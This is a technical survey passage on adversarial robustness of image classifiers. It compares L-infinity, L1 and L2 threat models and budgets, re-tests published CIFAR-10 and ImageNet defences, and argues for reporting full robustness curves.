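The first feature is strong because it usually equals the label. Each of the others is weak, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is shifted very slightly towards the label. The constant a sets how well the weak features together predict the label. With a = 2 and d = 3,072, η is about 0.036. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.4% of the time, but the sum of all the weak features does 97.7% of the time.

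An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, about 0.072, can make every weak feature point to the wrong label on average, but the budget is far too small to flip the strong feature. A second attacker, with an L1 budget of 2, can flip the strong feature. If this attacker changes the weak features instead, their sum moves by at most 2, while it averages about 111 in the direction of the correct label. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists only the first attacker, and one that adds up the weak features resists only the second.

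Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier's error rates against the two attackers average at least 1/2, which is the average a classifier gets by always answering +1. They call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

The proof compares two attacked examples. In the first, the label is +1 and the L-infinity attacker reverses the weak features. In the second, the label is −1 and the L1 attacker flips the strong feature. In both cases, the strong feature now points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The two attacked examples have the same distribution, so the classifier answers +1 equally often on both, which is right for the first and wrong for the second. The same holds with the signs swapped. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, so a classifier that scores 90% against one scores 10% against the other.

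The argument also applies to other pairs of norms, Lp and Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p is less than 2. L2 pairs with itself, so the theorem does not cover it and does not predict a conflict between L-infinity and L2.

A version of this result covers shifts and rotations. The features sit on a grid, the strong feature becomes slightly noisy, and the attacker can move it to any of N positions. A classifier can resist this by ignoring those positions, but then it loses the feature that protects it from L-infinity changes. With a = 2, at least 200 weak features and 49 positions (shifts of up to 3 pixels each way), one classifier can keep its error below 10% against the L-infinity attack and another can do so against the shifts, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two.

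Rowe and colleagues studied nearly the same artificial task, but with an attacker who first moves the strong feature and then adds an L-infinity change. They proved that no linear classifier scores above 50% against this combined attack, although a linear classifier can exceed 99% on unattacked data. Their result does not cover deep networks.

Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data and does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in practice, but they suspect that real networks learn superficial patterns with some of the same properties. Their result also depends on the attack budgets. When they lowered the L-infinity budget from 2η to 1.5η and raised the L1 budget from 2 to 3 in the same task with a = 2, a non-linear classifier could withstand both attacks with at least 65% accuracy.

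The task also has a strong feature that a small L1 budget can erase. Photographs have no such feature, since no single pixel distinguishes a cat from a truck, so the clean conflict in the theorem comes partly from how its designers built the data. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks against both L1 and L-infinity attacks, the best one fell only about five points short of what separate networks, each trained against one of the attacks, would allow. The theorem does establish that a conflict between norms can come from the data, so a failure to transfer isn't necessarily the fault of the training method. The conflict arises because which features count as robust depends on the norm, and that seems likely to be true of photographs as well.

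### What robustness to L1 and L-infinity together implies

Suppose a classifier does withstand both the L1 and the L-infinity attacks. Croce and Hein asked in 2019 what this implies for the norms in between, and L2 is the interesting case. For an arbitrary classifier, the answer on CIFAR-10 is disappointing. The shortest change that escapes both balls has an L2 length of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}\approx 0.218$$

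with ε∞ = 8/255, ε₁ = 12 and d = 3,072. L1 robustness alone already guarantees 0.217, so the L-infinity condition adds almost nothing, and 0.218 is less than half the usual L2 budget.

The guarantee is much better for a linear classifier. Such a classifier divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary, and if neither ball crosses the boundary, then no straight line between points of the two balls crosses it. The classifier is therefore robust on the whole convex hull, the region that such lines fill. The largest L2 ball inside the hull has the radius

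$$\epsilon_2=\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-t+t^2}}\approx 0.614$$

where t is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. Here ε₁/ε∞ = 382.5, so t = 0.5. This is above the usual budget of 0.5, so a linear classifier that passes the L1 and L-infinity tests on a picture must also pass the L2 test.

A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Let m be the amount by which an attacker must move the classifier's total to change its answer, and let w be the classifier's weights. To withstand the L-infinity attack, m must be at least ε∞ times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, ‖w‖₁. To withstand the L1 attack, m must be at least ε₁ times the largest magnitude, ‖w‖∞. An L2 attacker needs a budget of m/‖w‖₂, and since ‖w‖₂² is never more than ‖w‖₁ × ‖w‖∞, this budget is at least √(ε₁ε∞), also about 0.614. The L2 attack works best when the weights are moderately concentrated, and the two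 conditions together limit how effective it can be.

A neural network built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, divides the space of pictures into many regions and is linear within each. A guarantee that relies on this linearity holds only inside a single region. In 2019, Croce and Hein added a training penalty that pushes both the region borders and the decision boundaries away from the training pictures. This produced the first networks proven to be meaningfully robust under every Lp norm with p of at least 1. Two years later, they acknowledged that the method worked only for small networks and fairly small budgets.

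The later paper, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021), tested whether the linear rule describes larger networks. (It prints the radius as 0.6178, although its formula gives 0.614.) Croce and Hein took a network trained at 8/255 and briefly retrained it on L1 and L-infinity attacks, using several pairs of budgets that ranged from 16/255 with an L1 budget of 6 to 4/255 with an L1 budget of 24. The product of the two budgets was the same in every pair. For these pairs, the formula for arbitrary classifiers predicts L2 guarantees from 0.13 to 0.44, while the linear formula predicts almost the same guarantee for all of them. The measured L2 robustness curves were similar, as the linear formula suggests.

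The artificial task above contains a counterexample, so the result measured on one architecture does not hold in general. The hull consists of all weighted averages of an allowed L1 change and an allowed L-infinity change. With budgets of 3 for L1 and 1.5η for L-infinity, a non-linear classifier withstands either attack alone at least 65% of the time. But an attacker who combines them can set the strong feature to zero with a third of the L1 budget and cancel the weak features' correlation with the label with two thirds of the L-infinity budget. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

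The result also assumes L1 robustness, which a score at 8/255 does not establish. It supports testing under both L1 and L-infinity, and perhaps skipping the norms between them, but it does not justify testing under L-infinity alone.

### When a model ignores too much

Besides changing its label when it should not, a classifier can make the opposite mistake of keeping its label when the object in the picture has changed. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, calls pictures that cause this mistake invariance-based adversarial examples, and reports that classifiers trained for Lp robustness are more vulnerable to them than undefended ones.

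Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain the trade-off using ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that makes people assign picture x to a different class. If a model is robust only up to a budget below ε*(x), larger changes that preserve the class, such as a one-pixel shift of a roofline, may still alter its prediction. If it is robust to a budget above ε*(x), it must give the old label to at least one picture that people would label differently. No budget removes both errors if some harmless changes are larger than some harmful ones, as is often the case under Lp norms. In one of their examples, a change with an L2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm leaves the bird in place.

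A better distance measure would solve the problem, but finding a perfect one is as hard as classification. If a measure placed every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class, a program could label a new picture by looking up the nearest labelled one.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST. For each digit, their program tried small shifts and rotations to find the closest training digit of another class, then moved the original towards it within the budget. They made 100 such pictures for each norm and asked several people to label them. They counted an attack as successful if more than 70% agreed on a label other than the original.

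| Attack on MNIST | Pictures that changed class for people |
|---|---|
| None (unaltered digits) | 0% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, made by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, made by hand | 88% |

An L0 version of the attack, which changes as few pixels as possible, succeeded on 55%. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

A model with a mathematical proof of robustness failed on these pictures. The proof guaranteed that, for 87% of test digits, no L-infinity change of up to 0.4 could alter the model's correct answer. Within that limit, the model agreed with people on only 60% of the pictures from the automatic attack and 12% of the hand-made ones, the latter being about the rate expected from guessing. The proof was still valid because the model kept its original answers, but the changes to the pictures had made many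 of those answers wrong.

Robust accuracy requires a classifier to keep the original label throughout the ball, so it cannot detect when the classifier wrongly keeps that label for an image that has become another class. If the ball contains such images, a higher score can mean a worse classifier. Tramèr and colleagues found that more robust MNIST models disagreed with people about these images more often, and that even models trained at L-infinity budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to this failure than undefended ones.

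However, the MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times larger than 8/255, and it is easier to turn one handwritten digit into another than to turn a photograph of a horse into one of a ship. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, and they expected the same trade-off to appear on other tasks as models improved. Whether the trade-off already matters on CIFAR-10 depends on whether any change of 8 steps alters what people see.

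### What distances between classes can show

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance from every CIFAR-10 training picture to the nearest training picture of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.212, or about 54 steps of 1/255. The smallest distance between a test picture and a training picture of a different class was 0.220, or about 56 steps. An attacker limited to 8 steps could turn two pictures into the same one only if they were within 16 steps of each other, and all of these pairs are much farther apart than that.

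From this separation they derived that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to attacks of size up to r. Suppose every picture that the data source could produce is at least 2r away from every picture of another class, and the classifier answers with the class of the nearest such picture. An attack of size up to r leaves a picture within r of its own class and at least r from any other, so the answer stays correct (apart from exact ties at the limit). With the CIFAR-10 training distance, r would be about 27 steps, more than three times the standard budget.

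The theorem assumes complete knowledge of what each class can look like, but the measurements cover a finite set of pictures. Yang and colleagues recognise this gap and argue that near-collisions between classes must at least be too rare to appear in the test set. Labelling mistakes can also distort the minimum distance between classes. In SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they had to set aside three of 73,257 examples, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, to get a meaningful figure.

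A robust classifier may exist without anyone knowing how to train it. Yang and colleagues found that TRADES and other robust training methods did much better on training images than on test images, and they blamed current methods for the loss of accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also says the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

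The separation result also weakens the case for applying the mutual-exclusion theorem to CIFAR-10. The theorem's proof relies on the two attackers being able to make examples of opposite classes look identical, and L-infinity attacks of size 8/255 cannot do this on the measured images. But the theorem pairs an L-infinity attack with an L1 attack, and Yang and colleagues measured only L-infinity distances.

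The distance from a picture to the nearest one of another class in the dataset is only an upper limit on ε*(x), because moving that far changes the class. The class may change much sooner, at one of the many images between the two that aren't in the dataset but that people could still label. So we can't conclude from the 54-step gap that changes of 8 steps never alter the true class.

On MNIST, the distance between classes is a misleading guide to how much a picture can change before people see a different digit. The closest training pictures of different classes are 0.737 apart, more than twice the budget of 0.3, but Tramèr and colleagues changed the class that people saw in 21% to 26% of their pictures within that budget. L-infinity distance is the largest difference at any single pixel. Two digits will nearly always have some pixel that is ink in one and paper in the other, which makes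 the distance between them large, but people can recognise a stroke that is much fainter than full black.

The CIFAR-10 measurements thus allow for a classifier that scores 100% at 8/255, but they do not show that its answers would always be right. Checking that requires showing the altered pictures to people.

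## Published models re-tested under other norms and budgets

Geometry guarantees very little about how a model trained at 8/255 will do under L2 or L1 attacks, so it has to be tested against them. Scionis and colleagues, whose scores for a few models appeared earlier, did this for 30 models. Their scores are detailed enough to examine the convention's choice of both norm and budget.

### Thirty models under four norms

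Scionis and colleagues attacked 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, taken from RobustBench and the models' original sources, on 1,000 images each. Twelve of the CIFAR-10 models were trained for L-infinity robustness, four for L2, two for L0, one for L1, and one for a mixture of L1, L2 and L-infinity. All ten ImageNet models were trained for L-infinity robustness.

They ran AutoAttack at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets (8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1) and, on ImageNet, at 4/255, 3.0 and 40 for the same norms. AutoAttack only determines whether a model fails on a picture within one given budget. To get a whole robustness curve, they used minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to each picture that makes the model fail.

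One of these attacks is their own adaptation of the APGD search in AutoAttack. It first uses the gradient to estimate roughly how far away the nearest wrong answer is. When the search finds a change that fools the model, it shrinks the permitted region towards the size of that change, and when it fails, it expands the region again. The pool had seven attack methods, though not all work under every norm, and the result for each picture is the smallest distance that any of them finds.

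Running every attack on every model would take a lot of compute, so Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that need fewer queries (forward or backward passes through the network). They built each one by repeatedly adding whichever piece of an attack improved the estimate most per query, up to a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture. They chose the pieces using 17 models and then tested the ensembles on the other 13, where they did almost as well.

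### How far the order at 8/255 carries over

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, for the eleven L-infinity models that scored above zero and for three models trained under other norms. The two models from Gowal's group are labelled A and B.

| Model | Training norm | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | L-infinity | 67.8 | 71.1 | 11.3 |
| Cui | L-infinity | 67.8 | 70.9 | 10.3 |
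| Gowal A | L-infinity | 66.5 | 64.2 | 9.1 |
| Xu | L-infinity | 64.8 | 69.2 | 9.5 |
| Pang | L-infinity | 62.5 | 64.6 | 8.5 |
| Rebuffi | L-infinity | 61.9 | 67.3 | 14.7 |
| Gowal B | L-infinity | 58.6 | 65.8 | 11.1 |
| Chen | L-infinity | 57.9 | 64.9 | 10.7 |
| Rade | L-infinity | 57.6 | 65.7 | 5.3 |
| Addepalli | L-infinity | 51.1 | 58.4 | 16.5 |
| Engstrom | L-infinity | 51.0 | 59.3 | 4.7 |
| Rade | L2 | 44.1 | 77.1 | 43.1 |
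| Engstrom | L2 | 29.6 | 70.3 | 26.2 |
| Jiang | L1 | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |

The training norm affects these results more than anything else. Every L-infinity-trained model here beats all four L2-trained models at 8/255. Under L1, the L2-trained models score 26.2% to 43.1%, compared with 4.7% to 16.5% for the L-infinity models. The L-infinity models do well under L2, where Wang's model comes within 6 points of the best L2-trained model.

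Rade's two models are the closest to a controlled comparison, since both are ResNet-18 networks from the same paper. The L2 version scores 13.5 points lower at 8/255, but 11.4 points higher under L2 and 37.8 points higher under L1. The other model ranks higher on the 8/255 leaderboard but has almost no L1 robustness.

That leaves the question of order among the L-infinity models themselves, which is what the leaderboard ranks. Scionis and colleagues do not give a correlation, but their scores yield one. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings of the same n models:

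$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. It is 1 when the orders agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the eleven L-infinity models, the squared differences between 8/255 and L2 add up to 66.5, so the coefficient is 1 − 399/1,320 ≈ 0.70. Between 8/255 and L1 they add up to 188.5, and the coefficient is 0.14. Scores from the 12,000-query ensembles give 0.70 and 0.02.

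In a straight-line fit to the eleven models, each extra point at 8/255 goes with about 0.6 more points under L2 but only 0.02 more under L1. Comparing Engstrom's L-infinity model with Wang's, which is 6.6 points better under L1, therefore makes the L1 gains look larger than they tend to be. Pang's model is 11.4 points better than Addepalli's at 8/255 but 8 points worse under L1.

These coefficients come from only eleven models, though. If the models were a random sample of defences, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.9 for the L2 coefficient and from −0.5 to 0.7 for L1. A single model can also change the results considerably. Without Gowal A, the L2 coefficient is 0.85. Without Addepalli's model, which comes from a paper on training for large budgets, the L1 coefficient is 0.40 and the slope of the line is about 0.3. A twelfth L-infinity model, by Stutz, scored zero under all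 three norms. Including it would raise the L1 coefficient from 0.14 to 0.34 but would add no information about the models worth choosing between.

The models also differ in training method, training data and network design. Gowal A and Pang's model rank much higher at 8/255 than under L2, and they are the only two CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues attacked in half-size batches, which suggests that they are the largest networks. Their size may explain the difference in rank, or it may be a coincidence. At these budgets, the L-infinity order is a fair guide to the L2 order and a poor guide to the L1 order, but we can't tell from the scores which difference between the models is responsible.

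It is much clearer that the L-infinity models have low L1 robustness than how they rank under L1. However one treats Addepalli's model, the best L-infinity model scores 16.5% under L1, while Jiang's L1 model reaches 52.0%. Jiang's model holds up better outside its own norm, keeping 35.5% under L-infinity at 8/255 and beating two of the L-infinity models under L2.

On ImageNet, the same calculation gives higher coefficients, 0.78 between L-infinity and L2 and 0.76 between L-infinity and L1. Most of that agreement comes from a gap between two groups of models. Five models score at least 20.3% under L2 and 34.5% under L1, while the other five score at most 6.5% and 8.6%. The Rodriguez-Munoz model ranks first under L-infinity at 4/255 but fifth under each of the other norms.

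Two models near the middle of that ranking have similar scores at 4/255 but very different scores under other norms. At 4/255, Debenedetti's model scores 46.0% and Chen's ImageNet model scores 45.2%. Under L2 they score 27.5% and 6.5%, and under L1 they score 36.0% and 8.6%. Debenedetti's model comes from a paper on vision transformers, a newer type of network, so the architecture may explain part of the difference.

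L1 attacks can succeed without drastically changing a few values, because an L1 budget limits only the total change and leaves the attacker free to spread it. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat kept the L1 budget and added a cap on the change to any single value. On an ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with an L1 budget of 4, one attack succeeded on 96.0% of pictures without a cap and on 92.7% when no value could change by more than 16 steps. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and undefended model, caps of 32 steps or fewer preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success.

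Adversarially trained models varied more in how much their weakness depended on large changes. If an L-infinity model withstands every change of up to 8 steps on a picture, any L1 attack that succeeds on that picture must change at least one value by more than 8 steps. The L1 score does not show whether 12 steps would have been enough or whether the attack needed 200. Failure at 12 steps would be much more worrying for anyone relying on the 8/255 result.

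### From one budget to the whole curve

Testing at a single budget can be as misleading as testing under a single norm. Two models with the same robust accuracy at 8/255 may have quite different accuracies at 4/255 or 16/255, and if their curves of accuracy against budget cross, which model scores higher depends on the budget.

Scionis and colleagues proposed a score that uses the whole curve. They first build the defence frontier, an imaginary model that does as well on each picture as the best real model in the pool. If d(x; f) is the smallest change found for picture x and model f, the frontier's distance is

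$$d^{*}_{\mathrm{def}}(x)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{M}} d(x;f)$$

where 𝓜 is the set of models. The Defense Optimality Index of a model is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier's curve:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}}\rho(\varepsilon;f)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}}\rho^{*}_{\mathrm{def}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

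Here ρ is robust accuracy, and ε_def is the budget at which even the frontier model gets every image wrong. An index of 100% would mean that one model was best, or tied for best, on every image.

The area equals the average distance over all pictures, because a picture with distance d counts as correct at every budget below d and so adds a strip of length d to the area. Pictures that the model gets wrong unaltered have a distance of zero. Suppose that model A fails on three pictures at 4, 12 and 20 steps, and model B fails on the same pictures at 9, 10 and 11. At a budget of 8, B gets all three right and A gets only two, but A's average distance is 12 and B's is 10. The frontier's distances are 9, 12 and 20, which average 13.7, so A's index is 88% and B's is 73%.

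The choice of models in the pool therefore affects the percentages on this index but not the models' relative order. A new record-breaking model, for example, would lower every other model's percentage.

For L-infinity on CIFAR-10, the index and the 8/255 score rank models in nearly the same order. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.96 among the eleven L-infinity models, and none of the 20 models overall moves more than two places. Gowal A rises from third to first on the index, and slightly lower down, Pang's model overtakes Xu's. Addepalli's and Engstrom's models stay next to each other, but the gap between them grows from 0.1 points at 8/255 to almost 7 points on the index (69.3% and 62.5%).

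Under L2 the two rankings differ much more. Jiang's L1 model is 14th at the usual budget of 0.5 but third on the L2 index. Maini's model trained on several norms rises from 16th to seventh, while Wang's falls from fourth to eighth and Cui's from fifth to ninth. The L-infinity models resist small L2 changes well but lose robustness faster than the others as the budget grows.

Robustness transfers less well from L-infinity to L2 on the indices than at the standard budgets. The best L-infinity model's score is 92% of the best L2 model's at an L2 budget of 0.5, but 74% on the L2 index (60.5% versus 82.0%). The rank correlation between L-infinity and L2 scores across the eleven models also drops, from 0.70 at the standard budgets to 0.30 on the two indices. Transfer looks good at 0.5 partly because 0.5 is a small budget.

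AutoAttack has no L0 version, so the index is the only score available for L0. The best model under L0, at 72.2%, is one of two L0-trained models by Zhong. It scores 0.0% at the L-infinity budget of 8/255. Gowal A, which ranks first under L-infinity, ranks 13th under L0.

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack at ten budgets for each norm. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places across those budgets, and under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

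### How many curves cross under L-infinity

One remark by Scionis and colleagues seems to conflict with these results. They plot two pairs of models that change order above the standard budget, and they describe the L-infinity pair, Chen's and Rodriguez-Munoz's ImageNet models, as the only such case they observed. Yet Gowal A trails Wang's and Cui's models by 1.3 points at 8/255 and leads them by about 4 points on the L-infinity index. A curve that is lower at 8/255 but has more area beneath it must be higher at some other budget, so Gowal A's curve must cross the other two.

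The remark concerns only crossings above the standard budget, so Gowal A's advantage might lie entirely below 8/255. Gowal A would then need an average lead of more than 2.6 points over the first 8 steps, and would still have to fall behind by the time the budget reached 8. The 2.6 points come from taking 3.9% of the frontier's area, which is at least 8 steps times 67.9%, and spreading it over those 8 steps. The true figure would be higher because the frontier continues well past 8 steps. A crossing above 8/255 seems more likely, but the scores and indices alone aren't enough to confirm it.

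On ImageNet, at the standard budget of 4/255, Rodriguez-Munoz's model leads with 53.9%, followed by three of Singh's models (53.8%, 53.0% and 51.3%), Debenedetti's (46.0%) and Chen's (45.2%). If Chen's model overtakes Rodriguez-Munoz's at a larger budget, each of the four models between them must also change places with at least one of those two. At least five pairs, including the plotted one, would then change order above 4/255.

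Crossings under L-infinity are thus more common than that remark suggests, but on CIFAR-10 most of those in the index are between models a point or two apart. With 1,000 test images, a gap of 1.3 points is 13 images, which is too small to put much weight on.

### Earlier calls for full curves

The advice to report more than one budget is older than RobustBench. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, included a curve of attack success against budget in its checklist for testing defences. Its co-authors included Mądry, Goodfellow and Kurakin, whose papers had done much to spread the fixed budgets. A few months later, *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), by Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, named the robustness curve and presented it as a way to describe a model without first choosing a threshold.

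The checklist uses the curve of accuracy against budget mainly to catch broken tests that a single score at 8/255 would not reveal. Attack success should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%, since a large enough change to an image can always make the model misclassify it. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness, such as hidden gradients.

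In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They compared defences using two curves, one plotted against the budget and the other against the number of attack steps or queries. Against white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate than Mądry's network at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Dong, Fu and colleagues strongly advised researchers to make such curves their main measure.

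That crossing occurs at a large budget. Under one of the iterative attacks, TRADES failed on half the test pictures at a budget of 0.037 and Mądry's network at 0.030, or about 9/255 and 8/255. By 38/255 both models classify well under half the pictures correctly, so few people would probably choose a model for its performance there. Dong and colleagues also found that the robustness of the L-infinity models extended to L2, which is consistent with the later scores at small L2 budgets.

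Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a handful, and only five examined the budget at length. Risse et al. also looked for the reasons behind the standard budgets and found none.

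They then attacked public CIFAR-10 models with PGD at three budgets. The robust accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Provable defence (Wong and Kolter) | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Croce and Hein's penalty for several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

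Adversarial training is the best of the four methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. These reversals in ranking happen at budgets that people use, so they are better evidence than the reversal between TRADES and Mądry's network. But the networks were tiny by current standards, with two convolutional layers, and at least one of them had been trained for a budget of only 2/255. A test at four times the training budget is likely to change the ranking more than a test near that budget.

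Risse and colleagues also proved that a comparison of two classifiers at any finite list of budgets can be reversed at other budgets. For any two finite sets of budgets with no member in common, there is a classification task with two perfectly accurate classifiers, where the first is more robust at every budget in one set and the second is more robust at every budget in the other. In their construction, one class lies to the left of a line and the other to the right, with a wide gap between them. One classifier draws its boundary near the left group, so only pictures of that class are at risk of being misclassified, and the other draws its boundary near the right group. Each classifier's robustness curve drops at budgets equal to the distances between its boundary and the points in the nearby group. Alternating these distances between the two groups can make the curves cross any number of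 times.

It is an existence proof, and says nothing about how often real models behave this way. A related result concerns norms. For a linear classifier with weights w, switching from one norm to another only stretches the robustness curve sideways:

$$R_{p_1}(\varepsilon)=R_{p_2}(c\,\varepsilon),\qquad c=\frac{\|w\|_{q_1}}{\|w\|_{q_2}},\qquad \frac1{p_i}+\frac1{q_i}=1$$

where R is the share of pictures on which the classifier fails. The factor c depends on the weights, so two classifiers stretch by different amounts, and their curves may cross under L2 without crossing under L-infinity. Checking the whole L-infinity curve is no substitute for checking the other norms.

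The curves can also reveal a model that scores well at the training budget but collapses just above it, which can happen if training pushes the decision boundary only just beyond that budget. Risse and colleagues saw the curves bend at about the training budget on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing pictures, and took this as a possible sign of the problem. The CIFAR-10 model in the same plot showed no such sign.

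They also argued that a budget should suit the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of images from different classes in their sample was 0.27 apart under L-infinity, or about 69 steps of 1/255. In a set of German traffic signs, the distance was 0.07, or about 18 steps. According to the separation argument from Yang's group, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to half that distance, so 8/255 is well below the limit for CIFAR-10 but just below it for the traffic signs.

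### The case for a single number

RobustBench, which appeared later in 2020, nonetheless fixed one budget per norm, and there are still some good reasons to do so. If a defence claims robustness at 8/255 under L-infinity, a single counterexample within that budget refutes the claim for a given picture. Carlini and colleagues insisted on a precise threat model because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to test or trivially false, and they held that attackers should judge a defence only by the threat model it states. They also wanted evaluations to plot accuracy against the size of the budget.

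A shared budget, fixed in advance, also leaves less room for cherry-picking. Risse and colleagues pointed out that when two models' robustness curves cross, a researcher who can choose the threshold freely can make either model look better. This is a reason to distrust results at a single threshold, but it is at least as good a reason for everyone to use the same threshold. Researchers who publish curves can still choose which part to discuss. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes how some attack papers report success at a fixed budget and others report the median perturbation size, so readers cannot compare the results directly.

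The whole-curve index also involves a choice about which budgets matter. It has no ε, but it gives every step of budget the same weight, up to the point where the most robust picture of the most robust model fails. By then the attacker may have erased what the picture shows. Because the index is an average distance, a minority of very robust pictures can also offset many fragile ones. The score at 8/255 is more useful to anyone who cares about changes of up to 8 steps but not about changes of 40. Scionis and colleagues similarly advise users to consider where on the curve robustness matters for their purpose. They also note that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it can overrate defences that hide their gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly for that reason.

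The computation needed for full curves was once a strong argument against them too, and Risse and colleagues conceded that curves for the best models required a great deal of it. That argument is weaker now. AutoAttack spends about 6,700 queries per image on Wang's model at 8/255 alone, because it must run all four attacks on an image before counting it as robust. The 4,000-query ensemble produces the entire L-infinity curve with fewer queries, and on the 13 held-out models it came within about 1% of what the full pool of attacks could find. Covering all four norms at the top setting would take 48,000 queries per image, which is still a lot for a university group testing dozens of models.

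It would be sensible to publish robust accuracy as a curve across budgets, with 8/255 marked on it. Researchers who test a defence could release the size of the smallest successful change to each test picture under L-infinity, L2 and L1, which for CIFAR-10 is 10,000 numbers per norm. Readers could then work out the robust accuracy at any budget without running another attack. These data would have shown immediately that Chen's and Debenedetti's ImageNet models, whose scores differ by eight pictures at the standard budget, are far from equivalent.

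## Training experiments that change the norm or the budget

The published models differ in too many ways for their scores to isolate the effect of training at 8/255. A cleaner experiment keeps the network and data fixed and changes only the training attack. Croce and Hein did this in their 2021 paper with a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10. Against L1 attacks with a budget of 12, the network scored 6.3% when trained on L-infinity attacks at 8/255 and 59.5% when trained on L1 attacks. The L-infinity model's weakness under L1 therefore comes from its training, not from a limit on what the network can learn.

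### Training against two norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried in 2019 to train one network to withstand both L1 and L-infinity attacks. They used the wide network from Mądry's group, with a budget of 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255, or about 7.8, for L1. Both budgets are well below the usual ones, which raises the scores.

Training against L1 attacks first required a faster attack than the direct L1 version of PGD, which changes only one of a picture's 3,072 values at each step, the one with the steepest gradient. SLIDE, the attack developed for this training, changes every value whose gradient is above a chosen percentile, which is about 31 values per step at the 99th percentile. When the percentile stayed fixed during training, the network overfitted and did not become robust in general, so each attack used a percentile drawn at random between 80 and 99.5.

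They then trained in two ways. The "max" strategy attacks each picture under both norms and trains on whichever altered copy has the higher loss. The "avg" strategy trains on both copies:

$$\text{max:}\ \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big(\max_{i}\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big)\qquad \text{avg:}\ \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i}\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big)$$

where S₁ to Sₙ are the sets of changes allowed by each threat model. In the results below, in per cent, the last column is the union accuracy, the share of pictures that withstand every attack in the set.

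| Trained against | Clean | L-infinity 4/255 | L1 7.8 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, avg | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, max | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The max model lost 5.3 points of accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 0.8 points of clean accuracy, but gained 46 points under L1 attacks. Training against L1 alone also produced most of the union accuracy, while training against L-infinity alone produced little of it.

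Both two-norm models reached 100% accuracy in training, so their weakness was in generalising to new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggested that the networks may memorise the training data because they fail to learn features that are robust to both attacks.

Union accuracy is measured against an attacker who picks one norm for each picture. Tramèr and Boneh also tried an attacker who splits the budget between norms, and the max model's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0%. The drop is small, as their theory predicts for a network that is close to linear around each picture.

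### Multi steepest descent, and a stronger test of it

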